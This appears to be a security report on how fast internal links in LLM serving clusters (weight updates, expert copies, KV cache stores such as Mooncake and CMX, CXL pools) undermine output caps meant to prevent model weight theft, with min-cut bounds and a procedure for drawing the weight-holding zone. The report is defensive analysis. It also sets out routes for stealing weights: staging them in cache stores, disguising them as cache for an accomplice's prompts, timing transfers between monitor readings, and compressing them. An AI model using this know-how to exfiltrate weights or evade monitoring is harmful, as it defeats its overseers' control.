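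An inference server traditionally loads model weights from a storage system, but copying them from another running host is often much faster. *60x Faster Cold Starts*, by the video-model company Runway, gives speeds of 2 to 10 gigabits per second for downloads from cloud storage and 200 to 400 for links between GPU hosts. At those speeds, 1 TB of weights takes 13 to 67 minutes to download from storage, or 20 to 40 seconds to copy from another host. H Company, which develops AI agents, reports 341 gigabits per second for transfers between GPUs on Amazon's network.

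With NVIDIA's ModelExpress software, a worker that has loaded the model's weights signals that they are available, and later workers copy them from its GPU memory over RDMA. NVIDIA reports that ModelExpress can copy the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro into a new instance in under 10 seconds while the source continues to serve users. Moonshot's tool has a similar mode for instances that join a running service, but it sends the weights from the ordinary memory of existing hosts to avoid disturbing their GPUs.

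Storage can be fast. In NVIDIA's reference design, each node can read from storage at up to 40 GB per second, enough to read 1 TB in 25 seconds. This traffic stays off the back-end fabric, but it uses a network that also provides internet access.

### Updating weights during training

*Reinforcement learning* moves weights more often. Some GPUs generate answers with the current model, others use the scored answers to adjust the weights, and the new weights then have to reach the GPUs that generate the next answers. Both groups may sit idle during the transfer, so developers have worked hard to shorten it. These are published times for Kimi K2:

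| Software | Receiving GPUs | Format of the weights sent | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's fabric-lib | 128 | 8-bit | 1.2 s |
| SGLang, direct RDMA | 256 | 8-bit | 7.2 s |
| SGLang, broadcast | 256 | 8-bit | 53 s |
| vLLM, direct RDMA | 128 | 16-bit | 7.5 s |
| Moonshot's checkpoint-engine, broadcast | 256 | 8-bit | 16 s |

The times aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different hardware and included different steps. The slow SGLang result comes from a method that gathers the weights on a few GPUs and broadcasts all of them to every receiver. In the direct methods, many GPUs send at once and each receiver gets only the part it needs. Hao and colleagues moved 7.9 TB in their 7.5 seconds, enough for four complete copies of the weights at two bytes per parameter.

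Preparing the weights takes most of the time in the fastest transfers. In Licker and colleagues' 1.2-second transfer, the longest steps were reassembling weights that the training system had spread over many GPUs and waiting for other GPUs to finish. LMSYS also found that the transfer itself took the least time. Hao and colleagues calculated that the network alone could deliver a 2 TB copy to four hosts in about 1.25 seconds. An intruder copying weights that are already in their final form could skip the preparation.

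Reinforcement learning can run on a separate network from the public service. A developer who separates them can treat weight updates as abnormal in the serving cluster. Copying weights from running servers to new ones is harder to give up, because the operator would then have to wait for new servers to load the weights from storage whenever demand rises.

### Copying busy experts

Expert parallelism is another reason to move weights. Some experts receive many more tokens than others, and the GPUs holding them would otherwise delay the whole group. DeepSeek therefore makes extra copies of the busiest experts, and periodically updates which ones it copies, for example every ten minutes, based on statistics from live traffic.

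The prefill group has room for 32 extra copies of experts. Replacing all of them at once would mean loading about 82 GB of weights at one byte per parameter, an eighth of the model. In practice, many would stay the same from one revision to the next. The amount that crosses the network also depends on whether a host gets the new expert from another host, from its own ordinary memory or from storage. Even so, a monitor that treated any movement of weights as theft could raise false alarms several times an hour.

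### One library for cache and weights

Weights and KV cache move largely through the same software. Perplexity's fabric-lib handles both, as well as the dispatch and combine traffic. Mooncake developed its Transfer Engine for KV cache, and both SGLang and Moonshot's tool now use it to send weights. NVIDIA's transfer library, NIXL, carries KV cache when vLLM splits prefill from decode, and carries weights in ModelExpress and in Hao and colleagues' system. daily.dev's *Enhancing distributed inference performance with the NVIDIA Inference Transfer Library* lists both among NIXL's main uses. An operator who permits one of these libraries on the fabric is therefore permitting software that can move weights.

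This also weakens the protection from RDMA's remote keys, which relies on the host leaving its weights unregistered. A host that supplies weights to new instances has to either register the weights or copy them into a registered buffer on request. SGLang's direct method registers the weight memory of every serving engine at start-up, and the training hosts get the details they need to access that memory from the engine. They use this access to write new weights, and the permissions set at registration determine whether a peer can also read the old ones.

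Like the cache, weights can travel by one-sided writes or reads. In Perplexity's system, the training GPUs write the weights directly into the inference GPUs' memory. At Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, the inference side instead reads them from the training GPUs' memory. Both ends of these transfers hold the weights by design, and a terabyte transferred in a few seconds can be an ordinary update.

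## Where does the KV cache go when it is stored outside the GPUs?

KV cache stored outside the GPUs often goes to machines that hold none of the model, unlike weight updates and expert traffic, which run between machines that hold at least part of it. Operators build these stores because reusing old caches saves a lot of computation, and GPU memory is too small to keep them.

### Why operators keep old caches

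A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that open with the same 10,000 tokens have the same cache for those tokens. A server that still has the first prompt's cache can start prefill of the second prompt at the first token that differs. This is called *prefix reuse*. Prompts often share openings. Every user of a company's support assistant gets the same instructions at the top of the prompt, and each turn of an agent's session begins with the whole history so far.

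Serving software divides the cache into blocks and identifies each block by a hash, a short fingerprint. When a new prompt arrives, the software hashes the prompt's blocks and checks which of them it already has. UCM's *Mooncake Store*, documentation for a third-party connector, describes this kind of lookup in a pool that spans many machines.

Ding, Nishant and colleagues (2026), in *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference*, measured how much time reusing the KV cache saves. They sent the same requests repeatedly, so the whole cache was available after the first time. Loading it from the host's ordinary memory was between 1.5 and 100 times as fast as computing it again, with the largest gain for Llama 405B on eight H200 GPUs. These are best cases, since a real request usually matches an earlier one only in part.

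The caches share the GPU's limited memory with the weights. Elmeleegy (2026) calls GPU memory the most contested level of storage in *More Performance From Every Byte*, a post on NVIDIA's blog. Memory per GPU rose by only about 3% from NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chips to the Vera Rubin platform, while contexts have become much longer.

### Host memory and local disks

When GPU memory fills up, the serving software can move caches to the host's ordinary memory, and from there to its solid-state drives (SSDs). The data stays on a machine that already holds weights, and other hosts can't read it unless that machine shares it.

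In the H100 and H200 servers that Ding and colleagues tested, each GPU has a link of about 64 GB per second to host memory, and eight GPUs together reached 165 GB per second. SSDs are 10 to 15 times slower than the link between host and GPU. For Llama 405B, loading the KV cache from SSD was still 2.1 to 9.7 times as fast as recomputing it. For an 8-billion-parameter model on one H200, loading was only 0.38 to 1.27 times as fast, so the GPU could often rebuild the cache before it loaded from the SSD.

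Host memory is fast enough but can fill up. Ding and colleagues simulated ten-turn conversations with Llama 405B on a server with 2 TB of host memory. By its last turn, a conversation has about 56,000 tokens, which take up 27 GB of cache at their figure of 48 GB per 100,000 tokens. The server can therefore hold about 75 complete conversations. With 300 conversations, only 6% of the cache the server needed was in host memory, compared with 82% when everything fitted.

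### Mooncake's shared pool

Mooncake Store gets around this limit by combining memory from many hosts. According to Mooncake's documentation, each host sets aside a segment of its memory and registers it with a central process called the master. The master records where each block is stored but never handles the data. To save a block, a host requests space from the master and then writes directly to the host the master assigns. To load a block, a host gets its location from the master and reads it from there. The data travels over RDMA or TCP.

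Slides from Mooncake report transfer speeds of 87 GB per second with four 200-gigabit network cards and 190 GB per second with eight 400-gigabit cards. At either speed, the 40 GB cache that Llama-3-70B produces for a 128,000-token prompt moves in less than half a second.

Objects have no fixed lifetime. By default, the master waits until the pool is 95% full and then removes about 5% of the objects, starting with those not used recently. An operator can mark important objects, such as common instructions, to be removed last, but this protection lapses after 30 minutes without use. Removal only marks an object as deleted, so the bytes presumably stay in memory until something overwrites them.

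The store can also copy every object to a shared file system, one file per object. Mooncake sets no practical size limit on these files by default. Its documentation lists automatic eviction as not yet available, so a cache saved this way stays on disk until someone deletes it.

Any client of the store can read what another client has put there. The slides describe this as a feature, "storing one and usable by all". The call that reads an object takes its key and a place to put the data, but no credential. Another call finds every object whose key matches a pattern. An operator can limit access with network rules that control which machines reach the store.

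A machine can join the pool without running a model. In one configuration, it only provides memory and can't issue its own reads or writes. Mooncake reports that a storage node with 500 GB of memory and eight RDMA cards can start in under 80 seconds.

LMCache, the open-source library that Ding and colleagues used with vLLM, moves KV cache blocks between GPU memory and a storage backend that the operator chooses. The backend can be host memory, an SSD or network storage, and it determines how long the data stays and who else can read it.

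### NVIDIA's storage appliance

NVIDIA's CMX is a shared flash store built for KV cache. NVIDIA announced it in January 2026 under the name Inference Context Memory Storage and placed it between a host's own SSDs and general network storage. The cache sits on flash drives in separate enclosures, and a BlueField-4 processor with an 800-gigabit connection controls the drives. Each pod, a group of racks that operators install as a unit, has a total capacity of several petabytes.

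The enclosures connect to GPU hosts by RDMA, over what NVIDIA describes as the same fabric used for training and inference. This is a change from NVIDIA's reference design for its racks, which keeps storage traffic off the back-end fabric.

CMX is meant for data that the operator can tolerate losing. The prefill hosts can recompute a lost cache, so NVIDIA leaves out the replication and background checks of ordinary storage. NVIDIA gives no fixed retention period. Caches from inactive conversations can move to general network storage, which keeps data durably. NVIDIA claims up to five times as many tokens per second as with traditional storage, but doesn't specify the model or workload in its announcement.

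All GPUs and hosts in a pod can share the cache. A second BlueField-4 in each compute host handles the host's connection to the store. NVIDIA wrote in a June 2026 overview that this processor is responsible for "enforcing secure, isolated access". The hardware can also encrypt the data at full network speed. Encryption protects the data on a drive that someone removes from the building, but a host with permission to read an object still receives it decrypted.

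Other companies will build many of these machines. In a March press release, NVIDIA (2026) listed Dell, HPE, IBM and NetApp among the storage companies designing products around the same architecture. Mistral AI and cloud providers including CoreWeave, Lambda and Oracle planned to use it to store cache, and the first systems were due in the second half of the year. NVIDIA describes the network on its product page as suited to "large, multi-tenant environments", so one developer's cache may share a network with other customers' data.

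### Memory shared over CXL

RDMA copies data from one machine's memory to another's. *CXL* (Compute Express Link) lets a processor or GPU use memory in a separate box with the same load and store instructions it uses for memory in its own host. Several servers can connect to one box through a CXL switch, and each maps the box's memory into its own address space.

A CXL memory pool suits models with sparse attention, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, which selects 2,048 earlier tokens in each layer at every step. Over RDMA, a decode host normally fetches the whole cache before it starts, because the model's selections aren't known in advance. *SAC* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that with a context of 128K tokens and an answer of 1K tokens, the model used only 21% of the cache. The full cache takes up 9.2 GB per request. The paper's system leaves it in a CXL pool, and the GPU reads the selected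 entries as it needs them.

Even 21% of the cache is about 1.9 GB, while the answer is about 2 kB. A longer answer would probably use more of the cache.

Ma and colleagues tested SAC on one server with eight H20 GPUs, using a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 with 4-bit weights. They report a 2 TB CXL pool, but the two 256 GB devices they list total 512 GB. When every cache was already in the pool and the server handled up to 64 requests at a time, SAC generated an average of 2.1 times as many tokens per second as an RDMA pool across contexts of 16K to 128K tokens. The wait for the first token was 9.7 times as long with RDMA. When the server was writing new caches into the pool, the two methods performed about equally.

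The researchers emulated the RDMA pool in this test by keeping the cache in the server's own memory and sending it out and back through eight 100-gigabit network cards. They point out that a real network would add delay, so the set-up favours RDMA. But the cards are slow by current standards. With the 400 gigabits per GPU that Perplexity's H200 servers had, the bulk transfers would spend much less time queuing, and the gap would probably shrink.

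Reported gains for earlier CXL systems are of a similar size. Ding and colleagues report that TraCT cut the wait for the first token by a factor of up to 9.8 compared with RDMA. Beluga, which connects 16 hosts to 8 TB of memory, cut it by 89.6% compared with Mooncake and raised throughput 7.35-fold. Both systems use CXL to transfer the cache from prefill to decode as well as to store it.

Ma and colleagues argue that fetching selected entries over RDMA is impractical because in their measurements it took 4 to 20 times as long as reading local memory. *OasisKV* (Xiao, Niu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this delay by predicting which blocks the model will need at the next step and fetching them during the current one. The complete cache of the prompt stays in the prefill host's memory or on dedicated memory servers, and the decode host reads from it over a 400-gigabit network.

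The test used Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, with one H100 for prefill and another for decode. At the highest request rates, the system generated 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tokens per second as standard vLLM. Memory in the prefill server stood in for the remote pool, and the decode host's memory limit was deliberately tight, which increased the benefit of storing cache elsewhere.

In ordinary disaggregation, a burst of KV cache crosses the network before the answer begins. With SAC or OasisKV, the decode host may keep reading cache from the store until the answer is finished. A monitor designed for one large transfer per request would have to allow for bulk reads at any time.

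CXL also creates a path that network monitoring misses. If one host writes to the pool and another reads from it, data moves between them without passing through a network card or an Ethernet switch. Copper CXL cables reach only a few metres, so the hosts that share a pool are close together. Ding and colleagues, of the chip company Marvell, propose an optical version that would give 16 hosts access to 32 TB over data-centre distances. So far they have tested it only in emulation and simulation.

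### What a stored cache reveals

A KV cache is a record of the text that produced it. The same text run through the same model gives almost the same cache, so someone who has both the cache and the model can guess the text, run the guess through the model, and compare the result with the cache. A stored cache therefore needs as much protection as the prompts. If the weights are secret, recovering the text is harder for an outsider who gets only the cache.

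The lookup alone can reveal that a user sent a particular passage. Someone who can compute the hash of a guessed passage can check whether the store has a matching block. The operator can prevent this by mixing a secret into the hash.

An ordinary cache should reveal much less about the weights. The model produces each key and value by multiplying a vector by a weight matrix, and the cache contains only the result. Many combinations of vector and matrix give the same product. The matrices involved are also a small part of the model. In Llama-3.3-70B they contain

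$$80 \times 2 \times 8{,}192 \times 1{,}024 \approx 1.3 \ \text{billion}$$

of the 70 billion parameters, or about 2%. The rest affect the cache only indirectly, through the vectors that each layer passes to the next.

Someone probably couldn't recover the weights from a few caches, though this reasoning doesn't prove it. An attacker with a great many caches and the matching prompts would have far more detailed information than the model's answers provide, and could use it to train an imitation of the model.

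### Storage nodes and stolen weights

An intruder on a GPU host could send model weights to the store in place of a real cache. Mooncake's store accepts a key and a block of bytes, and NVIDIA describes the interface to CMX in similar terms. Such a store can hold a slice of the weights as easily as a layer's keys and values. A terabyte of weights takes up about as much space as 25 caches for the 128,000-token Llama-3-70B prompt, and at most a thousandth of a CMX pod's capacity.

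The KV cache store never runs the model, so someone listing the machines that hold weights could easily leave it out. But the hosts that hold weights can write to it very quickly. The table shows how long it would take to move 1 TB at the published speeds.

| System | Where the cache sits | Speed | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mooncake | Memory of GPU hosts or storage nodes | 87 to 190 GB/s, measured | 5 to 11 s |
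| NVIDIA CMX | Flash enclosures in the pod | 100 GB/s per BlueField-4, specified | 10 s |
| SAC | CXL memory pool | 64 GB/s per server with 8 servers sharing, specified | 16 s |
| OasisKV | Prefill hosts or memory servers | 50 GB/s per network port, specified | 20 s |
| Marvell's optical appliance | CXL memory pool | 128 GB/s per host, design figure | 8 s |

These are speeds for the connections, and flash drives may take longer to write the data.

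A store also removes the need to control two machines at once, as an intruder must when copying weights directly from one GPU host to another. The intruder could write the weights to the store in seconds and then lose access to the GPU host, and an accomplice could collect them hours later at a much lower rate. In a busy memory pool, new caches might push the stolen data out before then, but Mooncake's file copies would remain.

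The accomplice might not need access to any GPU host. Storage systems usually have their own administrators and management connections, and some send copies to a backup site. A vendor's engineers may connect remotely to diagnose faults, and they may take away failed drives. In a shared cloud, other customers may use the same equipment. An operator can remove some of these paths without harming the service, since the cache does not need a backup. The remaining paths affect whether the store belongs inside the weight-holding zone.

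## Do these links undo the narrow-output premise?

The narrow-output premise, taken literally, is false for every GPU host in the example cluster, because each can send far more than text to other machines. Whether the defence also fails depends on what an intruder gains by moving the weights from one machine to another.

### How quickly the weights could change machines

The speeds in this table come from *Prefill-as-a-Service* or follow from its figures, and the times assume 1 TB of weights.

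| What the speed describes | Speed | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| RDMA connection of one host at the main site | 800 Gbps | 10 s |
| Link between the two sites, fully used | 100 Gbps | 80 s |
| Cache from one instance of MiniMax-M2.5 with 32K-token prompts | 60 Gbps | about 2 min |
| Average cache traffic between the two sites | 13 Gbps | about 10 min |
| Generated text of the whole cluster, at two bytes per token | 6.6 kB/s | 4.8 years |

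Only the top two rows give the capacity of a link. If an operator served MiniMax-M2.5 and slowed each prefill host's connection to the minimum it needs, that would still leave a path that could carry the weights in about two minutes. The example's model needs much less bandwidth, but at the average rate of its traffic between the sites, 1 TB would still transfer in ten minutes.

These numbers are a serious objection to a defence meant to give people time to respond. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a theft as fast if it is over before anyone can intervene. Few organisations could investigate an alarm and respond within ten minutes. If an intruder can move the weights to a backup server that quickly and get them out from there, the cap on generated text has not protected them.

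The operator needs the links to run the service, so an obvious response is to keep them and watch what crosses them.

### What a monitor on an internal link would see

Weights and cache blocks are both large arrays of numbers, often in the same format. A common format is BF16, which stores each number in 16 bits. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the *exponent*, which sets the rough size of the number, and seven hold the *mantissa*, which gives its digits. A monitor could try to recognise weights by how often each value of these fields occurs.

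Researchers who compress model data have measured the *entropy* of the exponents, because most of the savings come from compressing exponents. Entropy is the average number of bits per exponent that an ideal code would need. For weights, *NeuralZip* (2026) gives 2.69 to 3.35 bits and *LCT* (2026) gives 2.58 to 2.70. For KV cache, *SplitZip* (Guo and Joshi, 2026) gives 2.89 to 3.59 bits across six models, so the ranges overlap. *LCT* also shows why the figures are similar. Numbers drawn from a bell curve and rounded to BF16 have an exponent entropy of 2.55 bits, so a low value mostly indicates that the numbers cluster around zero.

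*LEXI* (Sun, Kanani and colleagues, 2026) examined both kinds of data in one small model. Compression reduced the exponents to 36% of their original size in the weights and 43% in the caches and other intermediate values. Formats with fewer bits leave a monitor even fewer patterns to detect. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) found compressible patterns in the exponents of both weights and cache, but very little compressible structure in weights stored as 4-bit values.

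None of these researchers tried to tell weights from cache, and a test that used more than the exponents might succeed on unaltered data. But an intruder who controls the sending host can re-encode the weights before they leave. Legitimate traffic may also be compressed, since operators have a reason to adopt Guo and Joshi's compressor, which makes cache transfers up to 1.32 times as fast.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft of a standard for resisting the most capable state attackers, requires hardware encryption of all data that passes between accelerators holding protected models. The encryption is meant to stop someone who taps a cable from reading the data, but it also stops the operator's own monitor on that cable from reading it. The monitor can then measure only how much data passes and when.

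Counting bytes looks more promising, because the length of a prompt determines the size of its cache. A monitor that knew every prompt's length could calculate how much data each prefill host should send. But real traffic differs from that calculation when a session moves to another host or a failed transfer restarts. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) points out that the load on inference servers varies so much that ordinary swings could hide an intruder's activity.

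An intruder could evade even a perfect count with the help of an accomplice who posed as a customer and sent long prompts. The intruder could then send weights in place of the cache for those prompts. The prefill hosts in the example send about 1 TB of cache every eight minutes. If the accomplice's prompts made up 1% of that traffic, the weights could cross in about 13 hours without raising traffic above the expected volume. The count would slow the transfer substantially, from ten seconds to half a day, but that is still far less than 4.8 years.

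How often the monitor reads its counters also matters. The prototype in MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reads them every 15 seconds. At 800 Gbps, a link can carry 1.5 TB between two readings, so the first alarm could come after the weights had arrived.

A stronger check would be to recompute some of the cache. A trusted machine could pick requests at random, run prefill on the same prompts, and compare the results with what crossed the link. An intruder who disguised 1 TB of weights as caches for 32K-token prompts would need about 1,360 transfers. If the trusted machine checked a random 1% of all transfers, it would have about a one-in-a-million chance of missing all the fake ones. It would need access to the decrypted cache and would have to tolerate small numerical differences between honest runs. The check would usually finish after the weights had reached the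 other host, but the alarm would still be very useful if the intruder then needed years to get them from that host to the outside.

### Measuring what can leave

To find out how long an intruder would need, it helps to treat the machines as a graph. Each machine is a point, and each link is a line with a capacity in bytes per second. Let $S$ be any set of machines that contains every existing copy of the weights but not the thief's own computer. To reach the thief, the weights have to cross from a machine in $S$ to a machine outside it. The links that lead out of $S$ form a *cut*, with the total capacity

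$$C(S) = \sum_{u \in S,\; v \notin S} c(u,v),$$

where $c(u,v)$ is the capacity from machine $u$ to machine $v$. No more than $C(S) \times T$ bytes can cross in $T$ seconds, so moving a file of $W$ bytes takes

$$T \ge \frac{W}{C(S)}.$$

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) states the same principle for a whole data centre. If only 10 GB of data leaves, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. This bound holds for any method of attack, even if the intruder controls every machine in $S$, but it requires a complete list of the links that lead out of $S$.

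A link between two machines that hold the weights is not included in the sum, because both ends are in $S$. In the example, making the link from a prefill host to a decode host a thousand times faster would not change the bound.

A link from a GPU host to a cache node is different, because the node doesn't normally hold the weights. Suppose the node has one 800-gigabit connection to the fabric. If $S$ includes only the GPU hosts, that connection is part of the cut and the bound is at most ten seconds. Adding the cache node to $S$ replaces that connection in the cut with any links the node has to machines outside $S$. If it has no such links, the bound is years. Both bounds are correct, but the ten seconds is only the time the weights need to reach the cache node.

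The defender can therefore choose the set that gives the longest time. According to the *max-flow min-cut theorem*, a standard result about networks, the set with the smallest cut also gives the rate an intruder could achieve if link capacity were the only limit. No other set gives a longer time, so to increase it the operator would have to slow or remove one of the exits.

The bound also changes little for a thief who accepts some chance of failure. Rinberg and colleagues include a standard theorem on how many messages it takes to send a secret through a channel of limited capacity. For a file as large as a model, halving the required chance of success roughly halves the data the thief has to send. A thief who accepted a 50% chance of success would still need more than two years at the example cluster's text rate.

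### One cluster, with and without an extra exit

Without its link to the second site, and with one cache node added to the eight GPU hosts, the example's main site has nine machines that exchange data over the 800-gigabit fabric. In the sealed version of this cluster, the only exit is a gateway that passes answers to users, under a cap of 13.3 kB per second, twice the average text output. An intruder who took over all nine machines and used the entire cap would need 2.4 years to send out 1 TB, or 4.8 years if the users' traffic continued as normal.

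Now give the cache node a 10-gigabit connection to an ordinary company network, perhaps for backups, and put no cap on it. The fabric, the gateway and its cap stay the same. The capacity of the cut rises from 13.3 kB to 1.25 GB per second, and the weights can leave in

$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{1.25 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bytes per second}} = 800\ \text{seconds} \approx 13\ \text{minutes}.$$

The node can forward the data as it arrives, so the ten-second trip across the fabric adds almost nothing. Various changes to this cluster would have very different effects:

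| Change to the cluster with the extra exit | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|
| None | 13 min |
| Slow the cache node's fabric connection to 60 Gbps | 13 min |
| Slow the cache node's backup connection to 1 Gbps | 2.2 hours |
| Cap the backup connection at 13.3 kB/s, like the gateway | 1.2 years |
| Remove the backup connection | 2.4 years |

Slowing the fabric makes no difference until it is slower than the exit, and by then it would probably be too slow for the cache. The operator can cap or remove the backup connection without affecting any user.

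A fast internal link matters for theft when the machine at its far end has a faster outbound connection than the machine where the weights started, or one that is equally slow but less closely guarded. A cap may give the operator two years to notice a theft, but that time is of little use if nobody checks the logs for that connection.

Fast links can weaken the defence even if every exit has a cap, because they let an intruder combine the exits. In Rinberg and colleagues' example of a fast theft, 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. The same applies to clusters with separate caps. Suppose 1,000 clusters like the example cluster each have an exit with 6.6 kB per second of spare capacity. An intruder confined to one cluster needs 4.8 years to steal the weights. If a shared fabric lets the intruder take over hosts in the other clusters too, each exit has to carry only a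 thousandth of the weights, and the theft takes 42 hours. Clusters that share a fabric therefore need a limit on their combined output.

### How published proposals treat internal links

Rinberg and colleagues designed their defence on the assumption that an intruder fully controls the inference server, but that the server can communicate with the outside only through an API server, which relays users' requests and the answers. The intruder can therefore get data out only by hiding it in answers. Every outgoing message has to match a logged request, so unused capacity under an output cap does not by itself let the intruder send more data.

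A separate verification server reruns a random sample of requests to limit how much data the answers can hide. Language models normally use pseudorandom numbers to choose among likely tokens, so an honest server given the same random seed should produce nearly the same answer again. Small numerical differences between runs still change an occasional token. The verification server therefore scores how likely an honest server would be to produce each token and flags those that are too unlikely. For Qwen3-30B, this left an intruder less than 0.5% of the answers' data capacity, with fewer than 1% false alarms. The researchers estimate that stealing a 1 TB model from a service with about 1 TB of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

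Their assumption of a single interface is false for an individual decode host, which also connects to the fabric, but it can be true of the whole weight-holding zone. In that case, their method complements the cut, because the cap limits how many bytes leave and verification limits how many of those bytes can carry stolen data. For the 1,000 clusters above, 0.5% of the normal text output would be about 33 kB per second, so stealing 1 TB would take almost a year. This assumes the result for a 30-billion-parameter model carries over to one with a trillion parameters, which the researchers didn't test.

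The verification server needs a copy of the model to rerun the requests, so it also belongs in the zone. Rinberg and colleagues recognise the risk and suggest limiting the server's outbound traffic, possibly to its verdicts alone, which would add very little to the cut.

Brown and colleagues come closest to proposing a cap on internal links. They suggest *internal data transfer limits* between the servers that hold a language model and other parts of the service, such as voice and image generation. By their formula, an attacker who controls 200,000 user accounts and can use a tenth of the data sent to them would need about 16 years to steal a 3.6 TB model if users receive only text, but six days if users also receive images and half an hour of speech a day.

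Their solution is to generate speech and images on separate machines, connected to the language model by a link wide enough only for text. The link is internal to the service, but it carries everything that leaves the machines holding the language model's weights, so limiting it limits all output from those machines. This works because a speech generator needs only text as input. It wouldn't work for a model that produces speech itself, or for the link between prefill and decode, which has to carry gigabytes of cache.

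The main conclusion of Brown and colleagues is that attackers could shrink $W$, the amount of data that has to leave, by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss. A thief doesn't need a copy that runs efficiently straight away, and can repair some of the damage from heavy compression by training the model further. The lower figure comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose score on a standard knowledge test fell from 56.5% to 54.9% at 1.15 bits per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.52 bits, although the researchers gave it only a twentieth as much repair training. The higher figure is based on how closely the compressed weights of larger models matched the originals, and the researchers didn't test how well those models still worked.

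The compression factors are also relative to weights with 16 bits per parameter, while the 1 TB in the example already assumes eight. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the example's weights would shrink sevenfold to 144 GB, and sending them at the text rate would take about eight months instead of 4.8 years. At 0.1 bits, the level behind the most extreme estimate, they would shrink to 12.5 GB and take 22 days to send. An operator who bases a cap on the size of the file on disk may therefore have much less time than calculated. Compression reduces the transfer time over every route by the same factor, so it is a reason for a tighter cap but doesn't change which links belong to the cut.

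MIRI's prototype seems to show that serving a model needs very little internal bandwidth. The researchers measured an average of about 10 kB per second between two nodes during inference, compared with about 1 GB per second during training, and proposed a limit of 1 MB per second. The prototype was meant to let a developer prove to a government that its chips are serving users and not training a new model, so it did not test protection against theft.

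The cluster had four A100 GPUs on two nodes, linked by ordinary 100-gigabit Ethernet without RDMA. The models were small enough to run on one or two GPUs, so the nodes needed to exchange little data during inference. The researchers acknowledge that they left out KV caching and that production clusters are often much larger. They also found that loading a model exceeded the limit, and suggest exceptions for such transfers.

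The proposed limit of 1 MB per second would make the example cluster unusable. At that rate, the cache for one 32K-token prompt would take 12 minutes to transfer, and the cluster's prefill hosts together send data at about 2,000 times that rate on average. Expert parallelism exceeds the limit by far more, with each host in DeepSeek's 18-host group sending about 148 GB per second.

MIRI's idea fits modern serving better if the limit applies between groups of machines, because all the cache and expert traffic could then stay inside a group. The paper allows for this, and estimates the text output of a 72-GPU node at about 1.4 MB per second, based on 10,000 tokens per second from each GPU. At that rate, 1 TB of weights could leave in about eight days, compared with 4.8 years for the example, because the node would produce over 200 times as much text. Faster chips therefore weaken the premise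 just as a larger fleet does, even if the internal links don't change.

The draft SL5 standard places its limit in the same way. Hardware restricts the data that leaves a *Weight Enclave*, an isolated network for the systems that need direct access to the weights. Other systems that exchange large volumes of data with them can go inside too, so that their traffic doesn't use up the limited bandwidth. The standard also calls for monitoring, but requires the hardware limit to hold even if monitoring fails. It says the approach works only for models much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary.

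### When one host can reach all the others

A wide zone is riskier because many machines inside it can communicate freely. VMware, which sells software to divide up such networks, warns that every program can reach every other in a typical installation of Kubernetes, a common system for running programs on a cluster. An intruder who gets into a poorly maintained cache node may have a path to all the hosts with weights.

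The bound on theft already allows for this, as did Redwood Research's original proposal. In the sealed cluster above, an intruder who controls one GPU host that can use the whole cap needs 2.4 years to steal the weights, the same time as an intruder who controls all nine machines.

When a model is split across hosts, as in DeepSeek's decode group, an intruder who reaches more hosts gets more of the weights. But an output cap sized for the complete model still protects the weights.

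An intruder who spreads through the zone can also do harm that doesn't depend on how much data leaves, by reading more users' prompts and changing more of their answers. An egress cap does little to prevent this, so the operator still has reason to separate the machines within the zone. For example, a cache node doesn't need administrative access to a GPU host, and a decode host doesn't need to accept new software from a prefill host. The draft SL5 standard allows only authorised, signed software to run in a Weight Enclave. Such measures make it harder for an intruder to spread, and if they fail, the cap still limits how much data can leave.

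A large zone also gives the operator more machines to check for forgotten outside connections. Suppose each machine independently has a 0.1% chance of having an unnoticed, uncapped connection. The chance that at least one machine has such a connection is about 0.9% for the nine machines in the sealed cluster and 63% for a zone of 1,000. A single 10-gigabit connection could cut the time needed to copy out the weights from years to 13 minutes.

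## Where should the boundary of the weight-holding zone run?

Only the links that leave the zone limit how fast weights can be stolen, so the zone should contain every fast link. But the operator has to trust each added machine and check it for forgotten links to the outside, so the zone should include the machines that the fast links connect and as few others as possible.

### A procedure for drawing the boundary

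The operator starts with the hosts that hold the weights and lists every link that each of them has. The list covers the back-end fabric, the front-end network, storage connections, and the separate port through which administrators can restart a machine remotely. For the machine at the other end of each link, the operator then asks three questions:

1. Does this machine need the weights to do its job? If so, it goes inside the zone.
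2. If not, can the link's outbound capacity come down to somewhere near the rate of generated text without breaking the service? If so, the operator caps the link and leaves the machine outside.
3. If the link has to stay wide, what else can the machine reach? The machine goes inside, and the operator asks the same questions about everything connected to it.

The procedure ends when every link that crosses the boundary has a cap on outbound data. Inbound capacity doesn't matter, so prompts can arrive over a fast connection. The sum of the caps can't exceed the size of the weights divided by the time they have to stay safe. For 1 TB of weights that have to stay safe for one year, the limit is about 32 kB per second.

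At the main site of the example cluster, the procedure puts all eight GPU hosts inside the zone because each holds the weights. The cache node doesn't need the weights, but a single cache for a 32K-token prompt is 735 MB, so the node's link to the hosts must stay fast and the node goes inside too. Its backup connection then leads out of the zone, and the operator can remove it. The gateway that passes answers to users needs only text, so it stays outside, with a cap on its link. This produces the sealed cluster of nine machines described earlier.

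A link that carries only text can still have too much bandwidth. If the GPU hosts send every prompt to a logging server outside the zone, the prompts in the example add about 175 kB per second at two bytes per token, which is 26 times the data rate of the generated text. The gateway could instead log the prompts before they enter the zone.

Sometimes the procedure puts far too much inside the zone. A storage server might have a wide link to the company network, which has wide links to nearly everything else. The operator then has to break the chain where doing so disrupts users least, for example by giving the cluster its own storage server.

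### Four boundaries for the same cluster

The procedure takes the design of the service as given. An operator can change the design to shrink the zone, or accept a larger zone for convenience.

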